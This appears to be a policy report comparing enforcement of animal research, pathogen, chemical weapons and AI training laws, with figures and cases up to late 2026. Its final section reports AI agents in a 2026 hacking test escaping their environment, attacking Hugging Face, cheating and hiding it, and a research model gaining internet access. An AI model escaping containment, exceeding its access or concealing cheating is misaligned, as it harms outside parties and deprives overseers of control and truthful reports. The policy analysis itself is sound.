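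Once the work starts, the committee must inspect the laboratories and animal rooms every six months and fully review the project at least every three years. Until APHIS changed the rule in 2021, the committee had to review projects every year. The company needs an attending veterinarian, and someone must check on the animals every day. Researchers must relieve pain unless the experiment makes that scientifically impossible.

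Every year the company reports how many animals of each covered species it used and how many of them suffered pain, with or without drugs to relieve it. It must justify any pain it left untreated. In 2025, 770 facilities reported keeping or using 830,136 animals, down from 852,119 in 2024, according to the National Anti-Vivisection Society.

APHIS must inspect every research facility at least once a year. The inspector looks at the animals and their housing, and compares the committee's records with what the researchers are doing.

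### Limits on regulating the experiment itself

The U.S. Code bars the Department of Agriculture from making rules on the "design, outlines, or guidelines of actual research or experimentation", apart from a few requirements such as pain relief and the search for alternatives. When an inspector finds an animal suffering because a laboratory has broken the rules, the department can confiscate the animal only if the laboratory no longer needs it for the research. In Britain, an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive can immediately stop work with modified microbes if the inspector thinks it could seriously injure someone.

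The USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, described an experiment in Maryland in which researchers dropped chili pepper flakes into an animal's eyes to make them water. The committee had approved a plan to place a few flakes carefully on the cheek below, so this was a clear violation. If the committee had approved putting flakes in the eyes, the department would have found it much harder to object.

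The animal care committee only partly fills this gap. The Act does not require it to weigh the value of the results against the animals' suffering, although some committees may do so anyway. A human research board, by contrast, must decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable given what the study could teach.

### From citation to penalty

According to APHIS's *Animal Welfare Act Enforcement* (2025), an inspector who finds a problem typically gives the laboratory a deadline to fix it. If the laboratory misses the deadline, investigators may take up the case. Many cases end with an official warning or with a settlement in which the laboratory pays a penalty and gives up its right to a hearing. In more serious cases, the department's lawyers file a complaint, and an administrative law judge can impose a fine or order the laboratory to stop the violation. The statute caps the fine at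 $10,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation, and each day or each dead animal can count as a separate violation.

Animal dealers and exhibitors need a licence, which the department can revoke, and they can go to prison for knowing violations. Research facilities have no such licence and do not face the Act's criminal penalties. Fines are therefore one of the department's main tools against laboratories, according to Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States*, a summary of a 2025 report by the advocacy group Animal Welfare Institute.

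The best-known case against a private company involved Santa Cruz Biotechnology, a California firm that kept goats and rabbits to make antibodies it sold to researchers. Inspectors repeatedly cited it for failing to treat sick and injured goats, and in 2012 the Department of Agriculture filed a formal complaint. That October, inspectors found 841 goats at a site the company had not disclosed. The department filed two more complaints, and a hearing began in August 2015.

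The company settled in May 2016 without admitting wrongdoing. It lost its dealer's licence, gave up its research registration and paid $3.5 million, which was then the largest penalty in the Act's history. The case shows that the Act can end a private company's work with animals, but the department had unusual leverage because this company was also a licensed dealer.

Most penalties are far smaller. At a research facility in Missouri, a technician left a chinchilla in a cage that went through a cage washer, where water of at least 180 degrees Fahrenheit killed it. The facility reported the death itself and changed its procedures. APHIS reduced the penalty for good faith and set it at $3,000, which the USDA Office of Inspector General thought was $1,000 too low.

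### The Inspector General's findings

The chinchilla case comes from a 2014 audit that criticised how APHIS calculated fines. The agency started with the maximum fine and subtracted a series of discounts. The table shows the largest of these applied to a small research facility with a single minor violation.

| Reason for the discount | Largest discount | Penalty left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | $10,000 |
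| Small size | 43% of the maximum | $5,700 |
| No previous violations | 30% of the maximum | $2,700 |
| Minor violation | 17% of the maximum | $1,000 |
| Good faith | 25% of what is left | $750 |
| Agreeing to settle | 75% of what is left | About $188 |
| Agency discretion | 30% of what is left | About $131 |

This is an extreme case, but the discounts were also large for worse violations. The auditors examined 30 settlements from 2012, involving breeders and exhibitors as well as laboratories. Most concerned serious harm or deaths, yet APHIS had cut the penalties by an average of 86% from the maximum. Congress had raised the maximum from $3,750 to $10,000 in 2008, and the discounts offset the increase. Auditors had already found in 1995 and 2005 that violators treated fines as a cost of doing business.

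The agency also wasted inspections. Since 2001 it had made at least 500 visits to 107 research facilities that had not used any covered animals for more than two years, and in some cases for 13 years. Only eight of these facilities had asked for inactive status, which would have shortened their inspections. Others worried that registering again would be a burden, although it took less than a week. Of the 20 inspectors in the auditors' sample, 18 had skipped some of the research plans or annual reports they were supposed to review, and inspectors said they did not have time to review them all.

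Over three years, inspectors also cited 531 of 1,117 research facilities for failures of oversight by their animal care committees, most often for poor review of research plans. In North Carolina, a researcher with approval to induce diabetes in 10 rabbits used 46, and 21 of them died.

APHIS agreed to reconsider its discounts. Later audits, in 2021 and 2025, covered dog breeders, so they provide little direct evidence about laboratories. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025) examined whether breeders had corrected earlier violations. According to the Congressional Research Service, APHIS had not followed its risk-based inspection system for 95% of the breeders reviewed.

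### Fines have almost stopped

The table compares the Congressional Research Service's enforcement figures for the year to September 2024 with the following year's figures from APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries*. Both sets of figures cover everyone the Act regulates, including breeders and zoos.

| Action under the Act | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 209 | 240 |
| Official warnings | 134 | 275 |
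| Money from settlements | $461,675 | None |
| Fines in formal orders | $606,583 | $5,500 |
| Licences suspended or revoked | 16 | 3 |

Warnings roughly doubled while fines fell by more than 99%. A warning carries no fine, and APHIS does not consider it a penalty or an enforcement action.

The drop came after the Supreme Court's June 2024 ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which cast doubt on fines that agencies impose without a jury. The Animal Welfare Institute counted 63 fines in the 14 months before the ruling and five in the 14 months after it, none of them against a research facility. The timing suggests the ruling was an important cause, but APHIS was also losing staff, and a new administration took office in January 2025.

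NAVS's annual audits show the same change for laboratories alone. NAVS (2025) found that four of the 78 facilities it listed for violations in 2024 had paid or owed a fine for them. For 2025, NAVS's *Laboratory Animal Care Audit* (2026) lists 92 facilities with violations and no fines.

APHIS had 130 inspectors and inspector supervisors in fiscal year 2024, and 115 by March 2025. CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight* cites a lower ScienceInsider figure of 77 inspectors for about 900 research facilities and thousands of other sites. That count may leave out supervisors or reflect later departures. The USDA has since hired 12 veterinarians and given 98 inspectors refresher training, according to its September 2026 announcement, reproduced in WTAQ's *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare* (2026). This suggests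 that staffing is no longer falling, though the announcement includes no total.

According to the same announcement, enforcement actions have more than doubled compared with past years, and a new Animal Protection Bureau is meant to strengthen oversight. Most of the actions listed concern dog breeders, however. The Justice Department has also become more active. In February 2026 it obtained a court order that effectively stopped K&M Pets, a licensed animal dealer, from doing any work the Act regulates, according to Mondaq. Laboratories could face similar lawsuits, but there is little sign so far that they are the main target. The Agriculture Department plans to propose new standards for dogs in 2027, following a consultation that also covered their use in research.

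### Does registration change what laboratories do?

The case against registration is fairly strong because APHIS doesn't have to inspect a laboratory before it opens and has no licence to take away if the laboratory performs badly. It relies on fines, which it has nearly stopped imposing. Of the 92 facilities in the latest NAVS audit, 45 had been cited in earlier years too. NAVS wants to end animal research, but it took these numbers from the department's inspection reports.

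APHIS had a more favourable figure for 2024, finding 96% of licensees and registrants in substantial compliance, according to the American Kennel Club. That figure includes breeders and zoos, and facilities in "substantial" compliance may still have some violations. The 92 laboratories that NAVS listed for 2025 are about 12% of those that filed annual reports.

There is also some evidence that inspection changes behaviour. In 2005 auditors found that 13 of the 16 research facilities they visited had misreported their animal numbers. APHIS then told its inspectors to check the figures, and in the 2014 audit 13 of 29 facilities had errors in their annual reports or could not document what they had reported. The samples are small and the 2014 result was still poor, but errors became less common after inspectors began checking. The long fall in the number of covered animals does not show the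 same thing, because a laboratory can lower its count by switching from rabbits to mice, which are not counted.

Inspection reports are public, so they can also hurt a company that never pays a fine. North Forty News' *USDA Report Fuels Scrutiny of Fort Collins Animal Lab* describes how a February 2025 inspection added to public pressure on High Quality Research, a private laboratory in Colorado. The company responded publicly, and an advocacy group claimed that the company was shutting down.

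Prosecutors can use the records too. Fobar (2022) reported in *Toothless and 'paltry'* that inspectors had found dozens of violations in five visits to Envigo, which bred beagles for research in Virginia. The department issued no fines, but the Justice Department sued in May 2022 and the site closed that summer. Two Envigo companies pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay more than $35 million, partly for water pollution. Envigo was a licensed dealer, though, and a laboratory would not have faced the same criminal charge under the Act.

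Public reports are useful only if inspectors find the problems. According to CBS News, Wisconsin officials accused the research dog breeder Ridglan Farms of nearly 500 violations, but the federal government took no enforcement action. Ridglan released more than 2,000 dogs in 2026.

In February 2019, APHIS also decided, without announcing it, to conduct only partial inspections of laboratories accredited by AAALAC, a private non-profit organisation (Offord, *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs*). As a result, federal inspectors might not see some of the animals in an accredited laboratory for up to three years. Two animal protection groups sued in 2022, arguing that the law requires full inspections. As of May 2025, they were appealing the dismissal of their case.

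## Which enforcement methods worked, and what did they cost?

Inspectors found violations at 92 US animal research facilities in 2025, and the Department of Agriculture fined none of them. The inspections worked in the sense that they uncovered problems, but laboratories risked little by ignoring the findings.

An enforcement method can pass one of four tests and fail the rest, so a single verdict on whether it "works" tends to mislead. The first test is coverage, or how many of the people whose work creates the danger fall under the rule. The second is detection, or how often the authorities find out when someone breaks it. The third is stopping power, or the authorities' ability to halt the work once they know. The fourth is whether the rule reduces harm, such as infections, injuries and thefts.

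### Why it is so hard to show that harm fell

All these rules are meant to reduce harm, but there is less evidence about harm than about anything else. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) covers the incidents that laboratories reported to the select agent programme from 2004 to 2010. They reported 727 losses and releases, and no thefts. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 transfers, a fungus sample that a shipping company had destroyed. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped design the original rules, but thinks it is difficult to say how much they have done to keep pathogens from terrorists.

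If someone would steal a select agent once every ten years on average without the rules, there would still be about a 50% chance of no theft in seven years, so a clean record over that period could easily be luck.

The regulated laboratories also have no control group, because every US laboratory that keeps a select agent has to register unless an exemption applies. Germany is perhaps the closest comparison, because it relied on its existing biosafety laws after the 2001 anthrax letters instead of passing new ones. But attacks with pathogens are so rare in both countries that we can learn very little from comparing them. Comparing the years before and after the rules is not much better, since the rules also made laboratories report incidents that they could previously have kept private.

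### Six methods compared

Most of the usable evidence therefore concerns coverage, detection and stopping power. The table's ratings are rough judgements based on how each method has performed in the United States and Europe.

| Method | Coverage | Detection | Stopping power | Evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of materials through suppliers | High if there are few suppliers | Good for suspicious orders, poor after delivery | High before delivery, low afterwards | A few intercepted orders at most |
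| Facility licences | High for sites that officials know about | Good if inspectors visit often | High | About ten select agent laboratories lost permission to work by 2016; effect on accidents unknown |
| Personnel clearance | High inside licensed sites | Good for criminal records, poor for intentions | High against a person, none against a project | None measured |
| Funding conditions | None over institutions without public money | Weak, because it relies on self-reporting | High if the institution depends on grants | None measured |
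| Refusal of market access | High for firms that want to sell, none for others | Good, because firms must submit their data | High over the product, lower over the research | None measured |
| Delegated committees | High where the law requires them | Weak, because researchers supply the information | High on paper, lower if a sponsor can choose another committee | None measured |

Control through suppliers depends on the material being scarce. In 1995 an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group used a forged letterhead to open an account with the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories, and ordered three vials of plague bacteria. The staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and mentioned something about his planned experiments. The vials were already on their way. The staff alerted CDC, and police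 found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

This method usually fails because the customer finds another source. Morse points out that someone with some training can isolate many select agents from nature. Synthetic DNA may become another source. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) criticises the select agent list for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern.

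A facility licence works only if officials know where the work happens and what could go wrong there. It fails when a laboratory has lost track of what it has stored, or when the danger lies outside the terms of the licence, as with the drains at Pirbright. CDC identified one such gap in the Federal Register (2002), warning that altered microbes could be at least as dangerous as the listed agents. It asked whether laboratories should have to report and stop any work that made a microbe significantly riskier. More than 20 years later, the programme still requires special approval for only three kinds of experiment.

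Personnel clearance rests on the assumption that dangerous people have a suspicious past. The anthrax spores in the 2001 letters probably came from a federal laboratory, so the main threat may have been someone with legitimate access. This is why laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now keep assessing their staff after the FBI has cleared them.

Funding conditions and market access rules work by threatening to withhold a grant or permission to sell a product, so they fail against anyone who needs neither. Refusing market access also happens only after the research is done. By the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects the results of a bad trial, the volunteers have already taken the drug, so the agency needs its separate power to halt trials.

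Delegated committees need honest information and enough independence to act on it. Coast IRB approved a fictional device because it trusted the information submitted by the fictional company.

### Why combinations do better

These methods fail in different ways, so one can catch what another misses. If a committee and a government reviewer each overlook 30% of dangerous studies, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will get past both.

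Two reviewers of the same research often make related mistakes. If both rely on the researcher's report, and the researcher leaves out bad news, the second review adds almost nothing. This happened in the gene therapy trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, which three separate bodies had reviewed. A second check is most valuable when it has its own source of information, such as an unannounced visit or a laboratory test.

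Combining methods also helps when one supplies what another lacks. The FDA's power to stop a drug trial partly makes up for a review board's dependence on the company that pays it. The select agent programme combines inspections, background checks and controls on suppliers. Animal research has both committees and inspectors, but neither gives the government much power to stop a laboratory that keeps breaking the rules, and adding more inspectors would not change that.

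### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is another good test because its international inspectors go into private companies. The treaty took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member countries. It bans developing chemical weapons as well as making and using them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance.

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes the treaty's three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have certain legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Companies tell their government what they make and use, and the government passes declarations to OPCW. Inspectors then visit some sites to check the declarations. Governments must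 also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, and inspectors can visit most of these.

The table uses 2024 inspection figures from OPCW (2025). The last column shows how long it would take to visit every site once at that pace.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to visit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
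| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

The US select agent programme carried out almost the same number of inspections that year, 196, for only 230 registered entities. OPCW carries out far fewer inspections per site, although it sensibly visits the most dangerous sites more often. Its industrial inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in total, or about 11 each.

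The treaty covers most countries, but Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Oversight of small private laboratories falls mostly to national governments. In 2025 Britain licensed 11 organisations to use Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Yet only one British organisation appeared in the yearly Schedule 1 declarations to OPCW, and the only Schedule 1 site OPCW inspected was at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. British officials therefore seem to be the main check on private research with the most toxic chemicals. Their licensing works much like the select agent rules, and licence holders must report each year what they make and use.

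It is harder to judge how well the inspectors detect violations. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections they recommended that the declarations include more information. They took and analysed samples in only six inspections. The trade records are worse. Member countries declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Most of the discrepancies may be clerical errors, but it would be hard to spot a real diversion among so many.

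If a country suspects another of cheating, it can demand an inspection at short notice. The accused country can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. No country had used this power by late 2025, perhaps because governments are reluctant to make such a serious accusation or worry that they will be accused next.

Syria is the clearest case of deception. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW oversaw the destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents. Inspectors doubted that Syria's declaration was complete and kept asking questions. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production site, four research and development sites and activities involving six more chemical agents. Even so, 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still open at the end of 2024. The Syrian armed forces also used chemical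 weapons after the country joined. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been able to work in Syria much more freely, and OPCW (2026) says new information supports its earlier conclusion that his government hid the extent of the programme.

The OPCW was at least partly successful at detection, but it could not make a hostile government stop. This failure is more relevant to regulating states than companies, since a government can close a private laboratory on its own territory without anyone else's consent. It also shows how much the OPCW depends on national authorities to act on what its inspectors find.

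Having no inspections looks worse. Harris calls the lack of meaningful ways to ensure compliance the biggest weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, the equivalent treaty on germ weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after the treaty was concluded. Countries later negotiated a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Some US government departments had wanted to limit its effects on biodefence work and the country's biotechnology and drug companies.

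### What the rules cost

Before the current select agent rules took effect, the government estimated that they would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in 2003, Brickley reported. The highest figure is 31 times the lowest, presumably because a university with one locked freezer needs far less than a large laboratory complex. These are forecasts for a single year and don't show what institutions actually spent.

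The total bill is even less certain. The government counted 1,653 laboratories with listed agents or toxins, although some safety experts had expected only 200 to 250 to be affected. The total would have been about $39 million if all 1,653 had paid the lowest amount and about $1.2 billion if they had paid the highest. Many laboratories probably avoided the cost by getting rid of their agents. Morse reports that just over 400 facilities were registered at the end of 2012, but one facility can contain several laboratories, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Some scientists believe that curators destroyed many collections of microbes to avoid registering. Nobody has good figures on how many were destroyed, and some of those collections might have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

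*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of lost research. It compares the number of US research papers on anthrax and Ebola with the research money awarded, before and after 2002. Its control is *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the select agent list. The first three columns below use the study's figures, as Morse reports them, and the last two are calculated from those figures by division.

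| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise compared with *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

The rules explain at most part of the rise in research costs that the study found, because papers on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became more expensive. After allowing for this, the increase for Ebola is fairly modest. The usual summary, that the rules made research two to five times more expensive, therefore overstates what the study can show.

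Even the adjusted figures do not isolate the effect of the rules. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and some of the money may have gone into work that produces few papers. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable funding boom, so it is an imperfect control. Anthrax and Ebola research came under the same law but had very different results. Ebola laboratories already worked under very strict conditions, so the new rules may have changed less for them, but the difference could equally come from how the government spent its money.

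Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and participating institutions. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Some of those who left may have been students who had finished their degrees.

Interviews give a better idea of where the time went. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, reports that some scientists said paperwork doubled the time their work took. Others had spent research money on guards, walls and cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting access to a top-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998, but new staff in 2010 waited six to nine months just to start training in a less restricted one. The Army has its own stricter rules, so the select agent programme did not cause the whole delay.

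In surveys in 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% said they had used research funds for security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI's background checks as the most effective part of the system.

Their complaints were often about duties that seemed pointless. Casman gave the example of recording a sample's precise volume each time someone moved it within a laboratory. This adds little security for a living organism, and CDC had acknowledged in 2002 that quantities "may not be meaningful" for organisms that multiply. A regulator could drop duties like this with almost no loss of safety.

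Ethics review costs less than a secure laboratory, but it takes time. The figures, such as the 44-day average for full reviews at university boards, measure waiting time, not lost research. Some researchers can prepare other parts of a project while they wait, and nobody counted the studies that scientists dropped or never proposed. A delay matters most when the research is already helping people, as in the Michigan hospitals that had to stop collecting data on catheter infections.

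Delays in other regimes vary widely, and the projects are too different to compare fairly. But where the law sets a deadline, as it does for European authorities deciding on risky work with modified microbes, a company at least knows how long it might have to wait.

### Was some of the lost research the aim?

Defenders of these rules can reply that not all lost research is a drawback. The government wanted fewer people to have access to anthrax, so a scientist who gave up an old collection rather than register may have done what Congress intended. The same is true of the ten or so restricted experiments the select agent programme had prevented by 2021.

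When scientists complained that its security rules would hamper research, CDC replied in the Federal Register (2005) that "the first duty under the Act is to protect public health and safety". Others objected that the rules would isolate the few scientists who handled dangerous agents from their colleagues. CDC answered that waiving the rules would defeat the purpose of the law. It said it had considered the loss of collaboration as a cost but could not quantify it.

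This reply is convincing for work that is dangerous in itself, but much less so for research on vaccines and treatments, which the country needs in case of an attack or an epidemic. Morse cites two critics, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who worried that the rules might leave society more vulnerable by slowing this research. The number of papers per million dollars cannot settle the argument, because a paper on a new vaccine counts the same as one on making anthrax resistant to drugs.

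The reply also doesn't justify rules that burden laboratories without stopping anything dangerous. CDC originally wanted laboratories to inspect every package entering or leaving an area with select agents. Scientists pointed out that supplies and sterilised waste went in and out all day. CDC decided that inspecting only suspicious packages would serve the same security purpose, and the final rule required only that.

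## Does any law reach AI training today?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get permission before training an AI model of any size. The same company would need a licence to enrich a small amount of uranium or keep a vial of plague bacteria. A few laws apply during training, but they only require companies to notify, plan and report. Most other duties begin when a company releases the model.

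### Europe's research exemption and its early notice

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act (2024) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the model goes on the market or into service. On its own, this exemption would leave training outside the Act.

Article 52 nevertheless applies to some companies during that period. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. If a company commits on 1 March to a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it must send the notice by 15 March, even if the run lasts until summer. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold because they allocate computing power in advance.

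The two articles are compatible because the duty to notify falls on a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model and places it on the European market. The notice is therefore an early step in regulating a product. A company that trains a model only for its own staff, and never offers it in Europe, doesn't seem to have to give notice. The preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

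Companies do not need the Commission's permission to train a model. But a company with a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so it expects companies to assess risks during training too. It is unclear how far this expectation is consistent with Article 2. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

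### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times Europe's 10²⁵. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 29 days to reach Europe's threshold and about 290 days to reach California's.

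A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments in their release reports. The plan must cover internal use, including the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

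SB 53 therefore applies to internal use much more directly than the European law. But its revenue test works badly for research, because a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would not count as large and would not need a plan.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, its definitions and main duties closely follow California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

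Neither state requires permission to train.

### A federal reporting duty, and its repeal

For almost 15 months, the federal government had a rule aimed directly at training. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

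The duty resembled the notice chemical companies must give EPA before they make a new substance, except that the government had no power to forbid the work. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The government can still use older laws against particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around one model's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality at login. It therefore suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later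 that month. The controls were a strong sanction, but they restricted access to models Anthropic had already trained.

| Law | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission if the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the company means to sell it in Europe | Mostly exempt | Documentation; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models |
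| California SB 53 | Large developers must have a published risk plan | Large developers must assess the risks and send summaries to the state | Public report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Reports on current and planned training | Safety test results, whether or not the model was in use | No separate duty to get approval |

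### The accidents of 2026 happened before release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke out of the test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Roll Call reports that the agent ran on a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents were involved. They were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating.

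Sen. Bernie Sanders's office adds in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar intrusions by their own systems. His staff wrote the release to win support for a bill, but OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident".

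A law that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the test. California's duty to report incidents covers unreleased models, but it might not have applied either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that those attempts didn't show such an increase in risk.

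OpenAI has paused some work voluntarily. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists more measures. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

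OpenAI has also introduced two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before it moves from staff use to the public. Staff must present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. The first review addresses internal use, which most law barely covers. The reviews are structured much like the NRC's staged permissions for the enrichment company Centrus, except that OpenAI reviews itself and can change the procedure at any time. No outside authority decided when either pause should end.

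Sanders's press release argues that promises like these are not enough. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all said they would stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe, and the release claims that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its August pause two weeks earlier, but two short pauses at one company do not amount to an industry-wide commitment.

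### Which bills would require permission to train?

Members of Congress have proposed several responses, and most would leave the decision to train with the company.

| Proposal | Permission to train? | Main requirement or power |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Yes, after an initial pause on all advanced development | A charter from a new department, then approval before release |
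| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | No | Federal testing; no release by companies that refuse to take part |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | No | Published risk plans and outside audits |
| Shutdown bill (July 2026) | No | Government orders to shut down or limit a model in an emergency |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | None in the reported terms | Government power to block a release |

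The exception is the bill that Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

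This is close to the structure of nuclear law, which bans an activity unless it is licensed. It also resembles the European rule on class 3 experiments, where a company has to wait even if officials miss their deadline. An administration that disliked the bill could not weaken it by leaving the department unstaffed, because the pause would continue. But this would also let an administration block all advanced training by doing nothing.

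Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The department could also move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. The select agent programme has struggled because its list changes so slowly. This power would avoid that problem but would leave companies less sure what the law will cover next year.

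### What the bill would ban for good

The bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". The term usually refers to AI well beyond human ability, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it more broadly as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

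The definition in the summary includes systems that only "match" people, although press accounts mostly describe a ban on systems that surpass them. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person. A strict official might conclude that companies were already selling illegal systems, and the new department's tasks would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence.

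The bill also targets "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A developer may discover such abilities only after training, so it could follow its approved plan and still end up with a forbidden model.

People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Their summary doesn't define the term, which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Wilkins adds that individuals could be out of the industry for ten years.

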